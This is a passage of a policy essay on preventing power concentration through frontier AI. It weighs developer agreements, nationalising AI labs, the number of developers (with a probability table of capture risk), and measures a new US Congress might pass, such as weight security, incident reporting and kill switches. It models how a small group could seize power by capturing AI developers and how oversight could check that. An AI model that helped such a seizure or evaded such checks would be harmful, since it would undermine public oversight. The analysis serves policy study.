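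An agreement between developers would avoid giving one official control over all of them. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people") notes that Altman and Brockman name no verifier or penalty in their plan. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Without enforcement, the plan has the commitment problem Powell describes, because a developer about to pull ahead would gain by breaking its promise. Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

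### Public ownership and its critics

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the state should take the AI companies from their private owners without paying for them. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few oligarchs, and considers who controls it "a sovereignty question" that the people must win. He says the state could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

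His argument has force because shareholders did not elect the people who make these decisions and voters cannot remove them. But seizing the companies without payment would conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. It would also put the companies under an executive branch that already controls the military. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against a coup. Ackerman could answer that Congress might place the companies under an independent public board. That protection would depend on who appointed the board and whether a president could dismiss it.

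In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, doubts that the government could take control of such a company without causing it to fall behind. In his imagined scenario, officials force a company to remove a model's refusals. A few important researchers resign, teams need reorganising, and investors become nervous. The government has to rescue the company and demands board seats and security clearances in return. These slow the work further, and the government ends up controlling a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

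The scenario is invented, and it assumes that researchers have somewhere better to go. If the government took over every developer, researchers would have fewer choices. Their departures would also matter less once AI did most of the research, which is when control of a developer would be most valuable to a small group.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both "hard" nationalisation, or outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. Thierer thinks both rest on the mistaken assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that competition shows which products and methods work, whereas officials with a stake in some companies would start deciding which firms and uses deserved support. He prefers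 taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

Government stakes could make officials less willing to let a favoured company fail. But Thierer's argument depends on competition lasting, and training costs or automated research might end it. Without close competitors, the market would no longer disperse power, and a government that had refused any role in the industry might learn this too late to respond.

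### Few developers or many?

A regulator can inspect three AI developers much more closely than thirty, and with only three, thieves have fewer companies to steal model weights from. But if there are many developers, one group would have to control several of them before it could dominate the others. Whether it is safer to have few developers or many depends on how much damage a group could do by controlling just one.

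Suppose all developers are equally strong, and each has an independent 2% chance every year of falling under the control of someone who wants to seize power.

| Number of developers | Chance that plotters control at least one | Chance that they control more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.008% |
| 10 | 18.3% | About 1 in 80 million |

Having more AI developers makes everyone safer if a plotter needs most of the world's AI, and going from one developer to three brings much of that benefit. But it makes everyone less safe if capturing a single developer is enough, which might be the case if that developer's systems could help build a biological weapon, or if it could pull far ahead of the others before they noticed.

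The chances would not be independent, because many developers rent computing power from the same few cloud companies and use the same chips, and one government order can reach all the American developers. Ten developers under a president who can command them all might provide no more protection than one. The number of developers is also a poor guide to protection if they are very unequal, as the coalition model showed.

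A compromise is to keep a few strong developers and place people from several independent bodies inside each one. Embedded evaluators are a step towards this. Their reports would have to go to more than one authority, because a single recipient could withhold them from the others.

### What the new Congress could pass

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, credit the Democrats with at least 259 House seats. On that count, up to 31 House Republicans would have to help override a veto. Wiblin sees several measures that might attract that much support:

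- a requirement to protect model weights before training more powerful systems
- stronger export controls and action against chip smuggling
- whistleblower protection
- mandatory reports of AI incidents to Congress
- "kill switches" for AI systems

He is less sure about the last three. They would make a secret project harder to hide or easier to stop, although a kill switch would also give power to whoever held it. Tighter controls on chip exports have unusually wide support. House leaders of both parties want to add restrictions to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Export controls could also widen the American lead, so a group that seized control inside the United States would have weaker foreign rivals.

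Rules for the developers themselves are harder to pass. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure requirements for AI that helps to build its successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's version would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States could then still act if federal officials did not.

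None of the three speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December, who included Fiefia and the head of a technology trade group, predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Wiblin thinks only another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack would win enough votes for strict rules or change Trump's mind. Such an emergency could also help a president who wanted exceptional powers, so Wiblin's advice to draft good legislation in advance applies to safeguards against a coup too.

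Congress has some powers that don't require the president's signature. Its committees can make company staff testify under oath, for instance about which models they are training and which safety tests they have not published, and the Senate can reject nominees for posts that deal with AI. Congress can also put money for CAISSI, the body Wiblin considers most likely to regulate AI, into spending bills that a president could veto only by risking a government shutdown.
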